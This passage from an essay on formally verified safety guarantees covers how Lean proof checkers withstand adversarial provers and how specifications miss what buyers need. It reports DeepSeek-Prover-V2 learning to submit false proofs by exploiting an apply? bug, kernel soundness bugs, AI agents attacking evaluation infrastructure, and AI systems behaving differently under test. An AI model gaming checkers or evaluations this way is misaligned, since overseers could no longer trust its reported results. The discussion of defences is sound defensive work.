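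In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the AI that supplies the system and its proof has the same role as a contestant. In the water tank example, it could supply a controller that never turns on the pump. This controller would meet the 100-litre limit, and its proof would be shorter than the original. The household would notice within a day that it had no water, and an engineer could then add a minimum level to the specification. In other cases, a safety guarantee may not allow a second attempt.

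A DNA synthesiser that only has to refuse the sequences on a list could make an equally dangerous sequence that isn't listed and still meet its specification. The first sign of the gap could be an outbreak. The synthesiser's owners could then write a better list, but they couldn't undo the harm. Whether a second attempt is possible therefore depends on how soon people notice the failure and whether they can reverse it.

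The history of problem 124 is also a warning against trusting a specification just because it has been in use for a long time. Ten years without anyone finding a bad way to satisfy it is reassuring only if capable solvers have been looking for one. A developer could have such solvers search for unwanted answers before anyone relies on the guarantee, while those answers are still harmless. Someone would then have to recognise that an answer was unwanted. Bloom could do that in three hours because he knew of a 1996 paper that posed a harder question, but a new safety specification may have no earlier version to compare it with.

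## Whether proof checking withstands contestants who look for flaws

A search that finds the weakest reading of a problem can also find a flaw in the proof checker. A contestant who only wants a pass has no reason to prefer a real proof to a file that exploits such a flaw. In 2025 an AI prover produced several such files, and in July 2026 two independently written proof-checking kernels accepted a false proof. Even so, an organiser who uses all the available defences and keeps them up to date can treat a pass as very strong evidence that the contestant has proved the statement.

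### The kernel, the rest of Lean and the harness

Lean's kernel makes the final check on a proof, but scoring a contestant's file involves much more software. The rest of Lean reads the file, runs the tactics, compiles code and prints warnings. The software around Lean, called the *harness*, runs the submissions and records the results.

How much of this an organiser has to trust depends on how the harness decides whether a proof passes. If it has the kernel check a finished proof, a bug in a tactic can't cause a false pass. If it runs Lean on the file and passes the proof when no error appears, the organiser must also trust everything that produces Lean's error messages. The harness must also recognise every kind of failure. Leni Aniva, who works on a tool that connects AI systems to Lean, remarked in the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) that Lean has no single message for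 an incorrect proof.

Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in Lean while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes their screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to that one. The kernel was sound, but anyone who trusted the check marks would have accepted the nonsensical proof.

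### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

The best-documented case of an AI prover exploiting such a flaw began in training. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned by trial and error. In each round, it made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts. An attempt received a reward of 1 if the software accepted it as a correct proof and 0 otherwise. A file that the software wrongly accepted therefore received the same reward as a real proof, and training made similar files more likely.

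The flaw involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem to finish the proof. If it finds none, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so a human user can keep working. Lean should then warn that the proof uses `sorry`.

One of the false proofs was for a 2005 Putnam problem about an n × n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If a block of a rows and b columns contains only 1s, the contestant has to prove that ab ≤ n. This is a simplified version of the main step in the model's answer:

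```lean
a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp
_ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n           := by apply?
_ = n                          := by simp
```

The first and last lines convert ordinary numbers to cardinals (a more general kind of number, for the sizes of sets) and back, which achieves nothing mathematically. The whole problem remains in the middle line, and `apply?` didn't solve it.

But the conversion left one of Lean's internal bookkeeping parameters undetermined. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that this stopped Lean 4.9.0 before it had recorded the theorem or issued the warning about `sorry`, and that Lean reported no errors. The kernel therefore had no theorem to check, and the harness apparently counted the absence of an error or a `sorry` warning as success.

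People found the problem by reading the proofs, two of which Ren and colleagues had printed in an appendix. The day after forum members learned of the model, Wang Jingting, who had been trying out its smaller version, pointed out in Jiang's thread that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Jason Rute noticed that one ignored most of the assumptions it was given. Other members reran the proofs with different software, which reported them as incomplete, and a text search of DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions found a third such proof.

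Rute (2025) worked out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* which checks would have caught the false proofs. A forum member called GasStationManager then checked the miniF2F solutions with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with a reference copy of the statement.

| Check | Effect on the false proofs |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors | Misses them |
| List the axioms each theorem uses | Catches them, because Lean complains that the theorem doesn't exist |
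| Recheck the compiled file with lean4checker | Misses them, because the file contains no false theorem to recheck |
| Compare with a reference statement using SafeVerify | Catches the miniF2F one, with the message that the theorem is missing |

The main scores hardly changed. The miniF2F proof belonged to the development half of the benchmark, so it didn't affect the reported 88.9% on the test half. Ren and colleagues had claimed to solve 49 PutnamBench problems. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the leaderboard, ran SafeVerify on all 49 proofs, and every one passed. The score still fell to 47 because he found that two of the formal statements were faulty and much too easy. Later work, including *Goedel-Prover-V2*, uses 47.

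The two false Putnam proofs came from the 7-billion-parameter model, while the 49 came from the 671-billion-parameter one. In its revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the smaller model used the bug on several Putnam problems but said the larger model's output showed no sign of it. GasStationManager doubted the claim about the larger model. The false miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published solutions, and the larger model's count in that category had dropped from 18 to 17. This is fairly good evidence that the larger model used the bug at least once.

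Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but one case is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Rute was surprised that the model hadn't used `apply?` far more often, since it could have "solved" everything that way. But a model can exploit the bug without understanding it. Thomas Zhu, another forum member, observed that it only has to write `apply?` once and receive the reward.

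Forum members also disagreed about what was to blame. Rute at first called the problem a soundness bug in Lean, meaning a flaw that lets Lean accept a false theorem. Patrick Massot objected that the kernel had not accepted anything, and that the main fault was in the harness, which never checked for the kernel's acceptance. Rute withdrew the term. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20, but Massot's point is more useful to a contest organiser, because a harness that required a checked theorem, rather than an absence of error messages, would have rejected the false proofs in any version.

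### Axioms, placeholders and compiled code

The simplest way to cheat is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Placeholder proofs carry a similar risk. When an organiser posts a problem with `sorry` in place of the proof, Lean warns about the gap but still lets later code cite the theorem. A contestant whose file loads the organiser's file can then "prove" the problem by citing that theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that organisers instead use the keyword `proof_wanted`, which displays the statement without letting later code cite it.

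Compiled code is a harder case because it has legitimate uses. Some proofs require a long calculation, such as checking millions of cases, which the kernel does slowly. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation into a fast program, runs it, and has Lean accept the answer. This adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Lean also lets a user attach a faster compiled version to a definition without proving that the two agree. If they disagree, a contestant may be able to prove a contradiction. Both this feature and bugs in the compiler have led to proofs of false statements. SafeVerify therefore rejects every proof that uses `native_decide`, including correct proofs of simple statements such as 2 + 2 = 4.

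### The defences, in order

The organiser should first put the statement where the contestant can't change it. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* describes a contest on equational theories in which the judge writes the problem into a separate file under the name `Goal`. The contestant supplies only a proof called `submission`, and the judge checks that it proves `Goal`, so contestants gain nothing by redefining something in their own file.

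SAIR's judge also bans nine words, including `sorry`. A word list is a useful first filter but shouldn't be the final check, since the main step of the false Putnam proof used `apply?` and never mentioned `sorry`. SAIR backs up the list by checking each proof's axioms and other dependencies.

The next step is to export the proof as a plain data file, which the organiser can then move to a clean machine. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify doesn't protect against code that attacks the computer during compilation, so users should compile submissions in a sandbox first. In 2026 AI agents attacked the infrastructure used to evaluate them, so organisers should expect contestants to try the same.

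The organiser then lists the axioms the proof depends on and rejects anything beyond Lean's three standard ones. This exposes added axioms, leftover placeholders and `native_decide`. Checking the axioms from the export is safer than checking them inside the session that compiled the contestant's file. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, forum members found that a test version of Lean 4.19 could report no axioms for a theorem whose entire proof was the placeholder `sorry`.

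The next step is to recheck the proof in a clean environment with a strict tool, normally comparator, which combines the steps above and runs the kernel on the exported proof. The project dates from June 2025, a month after the DeepSeek discovery, and its page, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), warned that nobody had yet tested it independently. That December, Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, still called it a beta version at best but urged people to try it. It has since become the recommended tool for proofs that may be dishonest. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes homework software that now has comparator confirm the grade instead of relying on its own first reading of a student's file.

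Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they say that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. Comparator checks the contestant's export for the organiser's theorem, and in the DeepSeek cases the theorem was missing.

The last defence is a second, independently written kernel. Reservoir's *Comparator* lists nanoda, a kernel written in the programming language Rust, as optional. The events of July 2026 suggest that a contest with a large prize should require it.

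### Bugs in the kernel itself

On 22 July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept any statement as proved, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can do that already has cruder ways to cheat. Comparator wasn't affected because it keeps such code out of the kernel's process.

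The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

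The bug was in how the kernel handled a type defined inside another type. If the outer definition had an unused parameter, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it, so an attacker could hide a malformed expression there. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because the front end checks the parameter, so an attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the attack also worked through comparator, because the malformed definition survived the export.

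Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, which someone had reported and its developers had fixed the week before. The old version happened to accept the hidden expression. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

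de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, had argued in January that if several kernels all accept a proof, a bug is very unlikely to affect every one of them. Suppose two kernels each have a 1% chance of containing an exploitable bug on a given day. If the chances are independent, both have one on only one day in 10,000. This is sound reasoning about accidents, but a contestant can wait for the bad day, or search for one file that exploits both bugs at once. The chances aren't fully independent either, since developers copy designs and the same AI models can find bugs in every kernel.

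Independent kernels still helped a great deal, because the attack required two different bugs and anyone who had updated nanoda that week would have caught it. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* now runs a version of the attack against every checker in the public Kernel Arena.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected people who used comparator with only Lean's own kernel. The number is a little alarming for such a small program. But people looked hard, found the bugs, and published exactly who was at risk, and that process should leave fewer bugs for a contestant to find.

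Organisers often fix a version of Lean early so that every contestant works under the same conditions. This is reasonable for the library and the statement but risky for the kernel, because contestants can read about the old version's bugs. DeepSeek was using a version from the previous July when its model exploited the `apply?` flaw. An organiser could let contestants work in a fixed version, then recheck the winning export with the newest kernels before paying. A delay of a few weeks would have been enough to expose the Collatz file and is far shorter than the two years the Clay rules require.

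### Scoring by tests or by a model judge

Software contests usually score programs by running tests, so a contestant can pass with a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover. An AI judge's verdict depends on billions of learned numbers. When AI markers gave NVIDIA's Olympiad entry credit that the official graders refused, nobody could find the faulty line and correct it within an hour.

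A faulty kernel is much easier to deal with than a faulty model judge. Once Gopinathan had reduced the Collatz file to a short example, the developers could find and add the missing check. Anyone can then run the corrected kernel on all earlier proofs and see which fail. An organiser who retrained a model judge could not be sure that the retraining had not introduced new weaknesses.

Proof checking also lets organizers publish the judge and allow contestants to practise against it, which would make the other methods unreliable. SAIR gives every contestant the code of its official judge, and a contestant's program can submit attempts during the contest, read the error messages and try again. With a sound checker, this practice only helps contestants find real proofs. If the judge were a language model, contestants could practise until they found wording that it wrongly accepted. Publishing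 the judge does help a contestant who is looking for a kernel bug, but keeping it secret would prevent outsiders from confirming the result.

### What a safety challenge would inherit

The kernel checks a theorem about an AI system the same way it checks one about prime numbers. If organisers can write a safety claim in Lean, they can use every defence described above without modification. This is the strongest argument for modelling safety challenges on mathematics prizes, and the bugs of 2026 weaken it only slightly.

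Compiled code could be a bigger problem in safety challenges than in mathematics. A proof about a neural network may require arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, which would be very slow in the kernel. Organisers might have to allow `native_decide`, and therefore trust the compiler, to receive any proofs at all.

Proof checking also protects only what the theorem covers. *lean-zip* is a file-compression library written in Lean, with machine-checked proofs about its code. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* (2026) reported two flaws that an automated testing tool had found by feeding the library malformed files. Neither involved a kernel error. In the first, a tiny ZIP file could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. The cause was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs, which the proofs didn't cover. In the second,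 part of lean-zip itself used a file size without checking it, which let an attacker crash the program or make it hang.

Unlike a theorem, a verified AI controller has to run, so its buyer would need some assurance about the compiler, the runtime and the hardware as well as the proof. The buyer would also have to recheck the proof whenever someone found a bug in the proof-checking kernels that had accepted it, and be ready to switch the controller off if the proof failed.

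## What a safety guarantee has to state

Even if a proof passes every available proof-checking kernel, the theorem may leave out what the buyer cares about. People who know the subject have to read the theorem and decide whether it covers what the buyer needs. This takes minutes for a piece of arithmetic. For a messaging app, they first have to agree on what an attacker can do. For a chatbot, even the defenders of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write the theorem to be proved.

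### lean-zip and exact properties

The main property of the lean-zip library is an exact round-trip property, which requires that compressing a file and then decompressing the result return the original file. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude build the library with very little guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and it passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved the round-trip property for every compression level and every file smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (about a gigabyte).

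Claude chose the size limit because it needed some bound to finish the proof and this one worked. The limit is unrelated to compression. The theorem doesn't cover long videos, and this matters to anyone who backs them up, but they can easily find it out because the limit is part of the statement.

The property is also weaker than it sounds. Here is a simplified version of the theorem, with two functions that satisfy it:

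```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (_level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (_h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Both functions return the file unchanged, so no data is lost and no file gets smaller. A guarantee can't rule this out by requiring every file to shrink, because there are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, including the empty file. Two files would have to share a compressed version, and decompression could recover only one of them. The real lean-zip does compress files, but the evidence that it behaves like zlib came from the tests rather than from this theorem.

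Because a proof covers all inputs, a program can't pass by memorising the answers to a fixed set of tests. De Moura's claim that a proof therefore "cannot be gamed" holds only if the specification is good enough, since the two functions above also cover all inputs.

De Moura also suggests writing better specifications by letting a simple, slow program serve as the specification for a fast one. In slides from March 2026, he shows a three-line function that applies an operation to every entry in a tree-shaped collection of data. An AI wrote a more efficient version and proved that it always returns the same result, in about 70 lines. A program that does nothing could not pass this check. However, any mistake in the simple program carries over to the fast one, and nobody has a simple program that correctly decides whether a piece of advice is harmful.

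The round-trip theorem covers only compressed files that lean-zip itself produced, but an attacker would send other input. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes how a search using such input found the flaws in lean-zip's archive code and Lean's runtime. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the search wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

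This result is impressive, though much of it is probably due to Lean as a programming language, which prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. The part of lean-zip that reads archives had no theorems, yet the agent found no memory errors in that part's own code either.

### Signal Shot and the attacker

Signal is a messaging app designed so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a project to verify Signal's protocol and its code in Lean.

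Some of this work is as exact as lean-zip's. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) gives the example of a function that does arithmetic with very large numbers, each stored in five 64-bit pieces. The specification requires the output to leave the same remainder as the input when divided by a fixed prime, and each of the five pieces to stay below a given size. A mathematician can quickly read this and agree with it.

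The protocol is harder to specify. "Nobody else can read the messages" is false if someone steals an unlocked phone, so the statement has to list what the attacker can do and when. In Signal Shot's plan, the protocol work therefore begins with models of the attacker and definitions of the security properties.

One of these properties is *forward secrecy*, which means somebody who steals your keys today can't read yesterday's messages. Signal achieves this with a chain of keys. The phone applies a one-way function to the current chain key to get the next chain key and a key for one message, then deletes the old chain key. A thief who finds the current chain key can calculate later keys, but can't run the function backwards to recover earlier ones.

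If message 2 arrives before message 1, the phone has to move along the chain to decrypt message 2 but keep the key for message 1 until that message arrives. A thief who takes the phone in the meantime gets that key, so the simple version of forward secrecy is false. An accurate version needs an exception for messages that are still on their way.

This feature is easy to leave out of a model. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) compares earlier analyses of the part of Signal that generates these keys, none of which covered messages that arrive out of order. Its own analysis did, and it uncovered three attacks on forward secrecy, which Signal has since fixed.

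One of the three was in the written specification. At the start of a conversation, the recipient has no public key for the sender, so the specification's Python code stores `None`. When a message arrives with a public key different from the stored one, the code updates the recipient's secret keys. But an attacker could send `None` as the public key. Because this matches the stored value, the code would skip the update and calculate the message key from a chain key that was also `None`. Anyone can do the same calculation, so the attacker could forge a message that the recipient would accept.

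Cheval and colleagues found no app with this flaw, because apps normally run another protocol first, which sets up the initial keys differently. Earlier analyses missed the flaw for the same reason. Still, if a developer had proved that a program followed the written specification exactly, the proof would have guaranteed that the program contained the flaw.

Other attacks came from features that nobody had included in a formal analysis. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) describes two ways for a malicious server to insert messages into other people's conversations. One exploited how Signal matches usernames with phone numbers, a feature from 2022. The other exploited mistakes in how the Android app handled Sealed Sender, which hides who sent a message. This attack had apparently been possible since 2018. Signal fixed one problem two days after learning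 of it and the other after eight days.

Signal had already promised to withstand a malicious server, so researchers had the right attacker in mind but an incomplete picture of the app. In its later stages, Signal Shot will connect the protocol to the code and then study how the different protocols work together. This work is very important because the Sealed Sender attack arose partly from information lost between components.

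Cryptographers at least have a shared vocabulary for improving such statements. Two earlier analyses had proved that a conversation whose keys were stolen is secure again by a later message if the attacker only listens in between. Cheval and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which the attacker has to only listen for just one step during that time. Anyone who knows the field can compare the two definitions and see which is stronger. In April de Moura told a Lean meetup in Paris that AI will draft specifications too, but that confirming they express what people meant "remains the human job".

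### Faults in verified systems

It would be useful to know how often verified software fails for reasons its proofs don't cover. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent, even when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. They found 16 bugs:

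| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols the developers had verified. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and found many reports of them in mature unverified systems. All three verified systems were research prototypes, so the count of 16 is only weak evidence of how many bugs a commercial product would have.

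One server crashed while running code generated from a verified function. The function lists the requests another computer is missing, and it ran out of memory when that computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. It would have returned the right list with unlimited memory, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it used.

The most instructive bug was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to execute a duplicated request only once. If you asked a server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivered your request twice, IronFleet recognised the duplicate and added 1 only once. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification.

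IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the duplicates and that their definition of correctness didn't cover them. Fonseca and colleagues still counted this as a bug, because most users of such a system would expect protection against duplicates. Both sides could read the specification, but they disagreed about what it should have contained. The developers added a comment to the code saying that the specification doesn't cover duplicates.

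The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish a much longer list of this kind in *What the Proofs Assume*. (An operating-system kernel controls a computer's memory and programs, and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) The list includes the assumptions that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that run when the computer starts. It also includes the assumptions that the hardware works and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory.

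The developers acknowledge that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every way information can travel, but the model leaves out timing. Suppose a program takes 2 milliseconds when a secret bit is 0 and 3 milliseconds when it is 1. Another program with a clock can work out the bit, although no data has passed between them. The theorem is still valid for the channels it covers.

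This list makes seL4 easier to trust. A buyer can have someone review the 340 lines and add a separate defence against timing attacks if they need one. The developer of an AI assistant could publish a similar list, but it might include assumptions such as "users won't act on false advice", which are much harder to check than low-level code.

### Testing a specification with wrong answers

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to test its specification rather than the program. They also built a tool that automates this method by disabling parts of a program and rerunning the verifier. If the program still passes, either the disabled part did nothing important or the specification does not require what that part did.

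Benchmarks for AI systems now use a similar idea. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, collected 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with examples that a correct specification must accept and examples that it must reject. One task is to remove an entry from a list. If you remove the entry at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], counting from 0, you should get [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has three conditions, and a different wrong output tests each one:

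| Wrong output | Condition that rejects it |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The new list has exactly one entry fewer |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Entries before the removed one don't change |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Entries after the removed one move one place to the left |

If the author had forgotten the condition about later entries, the specification would still accept the right output, so examples of correct behaviour would not expose the omission. But it would also accept the wrong output [1, 2, 4, 4], and testing that case would show the author that a condition was missing. The typical VERINA task has 12 cases to reject and 5 to accept.

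In 2025, Ye and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%. It proved that the code met the specification in only 4.9% of cases on the first attempt. The proof figure is badly out of date, and the others probably are too. It is still interesting that o3 was better at writing code than at stating exactly what the code should do.

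*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. For each of 161 problems, the AI must write a specification that matches a hidden reference, then write a program that provably satisfies it. A match with the reference covers every possible input, while VERINA's examples cover only a few. But if the reference omits a condition, an AI that also omits it passes, and one that includes it fails. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of this kind of benchmark, corrected faulty entries during its experiments and argues that the errors it found reveal a weakness in CLEVER's scoring.

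According to the audit, most benchmarks for verified programming supply the specification and test only how well AI systems write programs and proofs to meet it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) is one example. These benchmarks are useful, but they can't show whether an AI would have written the right specification.

Organisers of a safety challenge could test a draft specification with wrong answers too, by collecting examples of behaviour that everyone agrees is unacceptable and checking that the draft rejects them. Getting enough examples is difficult. A computer can produce a list that is certain to be wrong by changing one number in a correct list, but changing one word in a piece of medical advice may make it better, worse or no different, and a person has to decide which.

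### Guarantees about neural networks

The most common type of formal guarantee for a neural network covers small changes to its input. Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers, x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, and chooses "stop" over "go" by a margin of 3x − 2y, which is 1.2. If each number can change by up to 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The margin stays above zero, so the network still chooses "stop". If each number can change by up to 0.25, the margin can fall by 1.25, so the choice may flip. Researchers use more elaborate versions of this calculation to prove similar bounds for larger networks.

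Anyone can read and accept such a statement, but it doesn't show that "stop" was the right choice. It also covers only inputs very close to the original, such as a photograph with the brightness of each pixel changed slightly. Fog or a child stepping into the road would change the picture far more.

To guarantee that a car's camera recognises pedestrians, someone would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers can avoid this by writing a specification for the whole car, such as that it must keep a minimum distance from every object while the car is moving. That is much easier to state, but the proof then needs a model of the brakes, the road and the other drivers.

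A guarantee can also cover a network's average accuracy over all inputs. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they had trained to find the largest number in a list. If the list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. A computer can try them all and count the correct answers, which proves the network's average accuracy. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ lists, far too many to try.

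Gross and colleagues therefore looked for *compact proofs*, which use knowledge of how a network works to cover many inputs at once. They compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the network, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding was more accurate. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated from parts of the network with no clear structure. Larger networks probably have many more such parts.

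Even a very good accuracy bound would be far from a proof of safety. A network that is right on 99.9% of the 16,777,216 lists is wrong on about 16,777 of them, and an adversary could choose one of those every time. The task also has an unusually simple definition of a right answer. Nobody can define a good answer to a medical question in one line, so nobody can count how often a network gives one.

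Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can fully capture a concept like "harm". Young treats the true meaning of harm as a random variable O, whose entropy H(O) measures how uncertain it is. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much a specification S reveals about O. Young concludes that I(O; S) < H(O) whenever the concept is ambiguous or depends on context.

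The conclusion may well be true, but this inequality doesn't establish it. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; S) is at most H(O), and the two are equal if the specification settles every case correctly. For example, if half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, and I(O; S) is also 1 bit when the specification classifies every case correctly. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is the point in dispute.

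Young's practical proposal doesn't depend on that argument. Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker cuts the power whatever is plugged in. Such limits also make good formal statements because engineers can measure all three quantities.

### Effects on the world

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, to develop the guaranteed safe AI approach and apply it in fields such as energy. British grid operators have to keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, so a specification might require an AI controller to keep it between 49.5 and 50.5. But the controller could meet that specification by cutting off power to a city whenever demand was high.

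The specification therefore has to limit power cuts too, and someone has to decide which customers lose power first in an emergency. De Moura likewise says that specifications for medical devices, voting systems and AI safety monitors contain value judgements as well as logic.

Suppose an AI agent shops for its owner, who wants it to spend no more than £200. A small program between the agent and the bank could add up the payments and refuse any that would take the total over the limit. This program would be easy to prove correct, and the proof would hold whatever kind of AI the agent was.

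But the agent might email a supplier and agree to a £5,000 contract, and the supplier would bill the owner directly. The proof covers only payments made through one program, just as seL4's confidentiality proof covers only some of the ways a secret can leak. A guarantee that the agent never costs its owner more than £200 would need a model of contract law and of what suppliers think the agent has promised them.

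The proof about the 100-litre tank depended on the pump's true speed. A taller tank, with a valve that closes slowly, depends on more such facts. Consider one whose rim is 10 metres high. A controller begins to close the inlet valve when the water reaches 9.5 metres. The valve takes up to 20 seconds to close, and the water rises by at most 0.02 metres per second. It therefore rises by at most another 0.4 metres and stops at 9.9 metres or lower. In Lean:

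```lean
theorem stays_under_rim (start rate delay : ℝ)
    (h_start : start ≤ 9.5)               -- the valve starts to close by 9.5 m
    (h_rate : rate ≤ 0.02)                -- the water rises at most 0.02 m/s
    (h_delay : 0 ≤ delay ∧ delay ≤ 20) :  -- the valve closes within 20 s
    start + rate * delay ≤ 9.9 := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.mpr h_rate) h_delay.1, h_delay.2]
```

If the water rises by 0.03 metres per second, it rises another 0.6 metres and reaches 10.1 metres, which is over the rim. The theorem is still true, because it covers only rates up to 0.02 metres per second, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof after the overflow.

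The kernel checks a fact about three numbers. Only the comments, which the kernel ignores, connect those numbers to a water tank, so someone has to make sure that the connection is right. For instance, if the level sensor reads 0.15 metres too low, the valve starts to close at 9.65 metres and the water can reach 10.05 metres.

As with the pump, a controller that never lets any water in passes unless the engineer requires a minimum level of, say, 2 metres. To prove that a controller keeps the water at or above that level, the engineer has to assume that the supply pipe never runs dry and that people don't use water faster than it comes in. The minimum makes the specification more useful, but it also adds assumptions to the model that could be wrong.

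### When the model may be wrong

Probabilities make it easier to see how much a proof is worth when the model is uncertain. Let p be the highest probability of harm if the model is right, and let q be the probability that the model is wrong. Harm can happen with a right model or with a wrong one, so

P(harm) = P(harm and model right) + P(harm and model wrong) ≤ p + q.

The probability that the model is right and harm occurs is at most p. The probability that the model is wrong and harm occurs can't exceed the probability that the model is wrong, which is at most q.

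Suppose a proof shows that the risk of failure, p, is one in a million if the model of the system is right, and engineers think there is a 5% chance, q, that the model is wrong. The bound on the total risk is then 0.050001. Proving that p = 0 would lower the bound only to 0.05, while reducing q from 5% to 4% would lower it 10,000 times as much. A certificate that gave only the value of p would make the system look about 50,000 times safer than anyone had shown it to be.

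This is an upper bound, and the real risk may be much lower because many errors in a model are harmless. For example, if the water rises by 0.024 metres per second, the tank theorem's assumption is false, but the water still stops at 9.98 metres. But even if only one modelling error in ten led to harm, those errors would add 0.005 to the risk, 5,000 times p.

The proof may still have been well worth having, because without it the controller might have had a 10% chance of flooding the building even if the model was correct. But once p is far below q, further work on the proof barely reduces the risk, and the effort should go into checking whether the model is right.

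Repeated trials can provide some of that evidence. If q were 0.05, the chance of 59 independent trials without a failure would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 trials without a failure are fairly good evidence that q is below 0.05. In general, it takes about 3/q trials without a failure to reach the same confidence. That means about 3,000 trials for a q of 0.001, and about 3 million to match a p of one in a million.

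An engineer could open and close a valve 3,000 times, but the trials count as evidence only if they resemble real use. Trials run only in a dry summer reveal little about how fast the water rises in a flood. Nobody can run thousands of independent trials of a national power cut. An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over.

Making the model's assumptions easier to satisfy often takes less work than gathering more evidence that they hold. A narrow inlet pipe that can't deliver more than 0.02 metres per second would do more to keep the tank safe than another year of measurements. The engineer could also add a safety margin by starting to close the valve at 9 metres, which would make the tank safe at any fill rate up to 0.05 metres per second.

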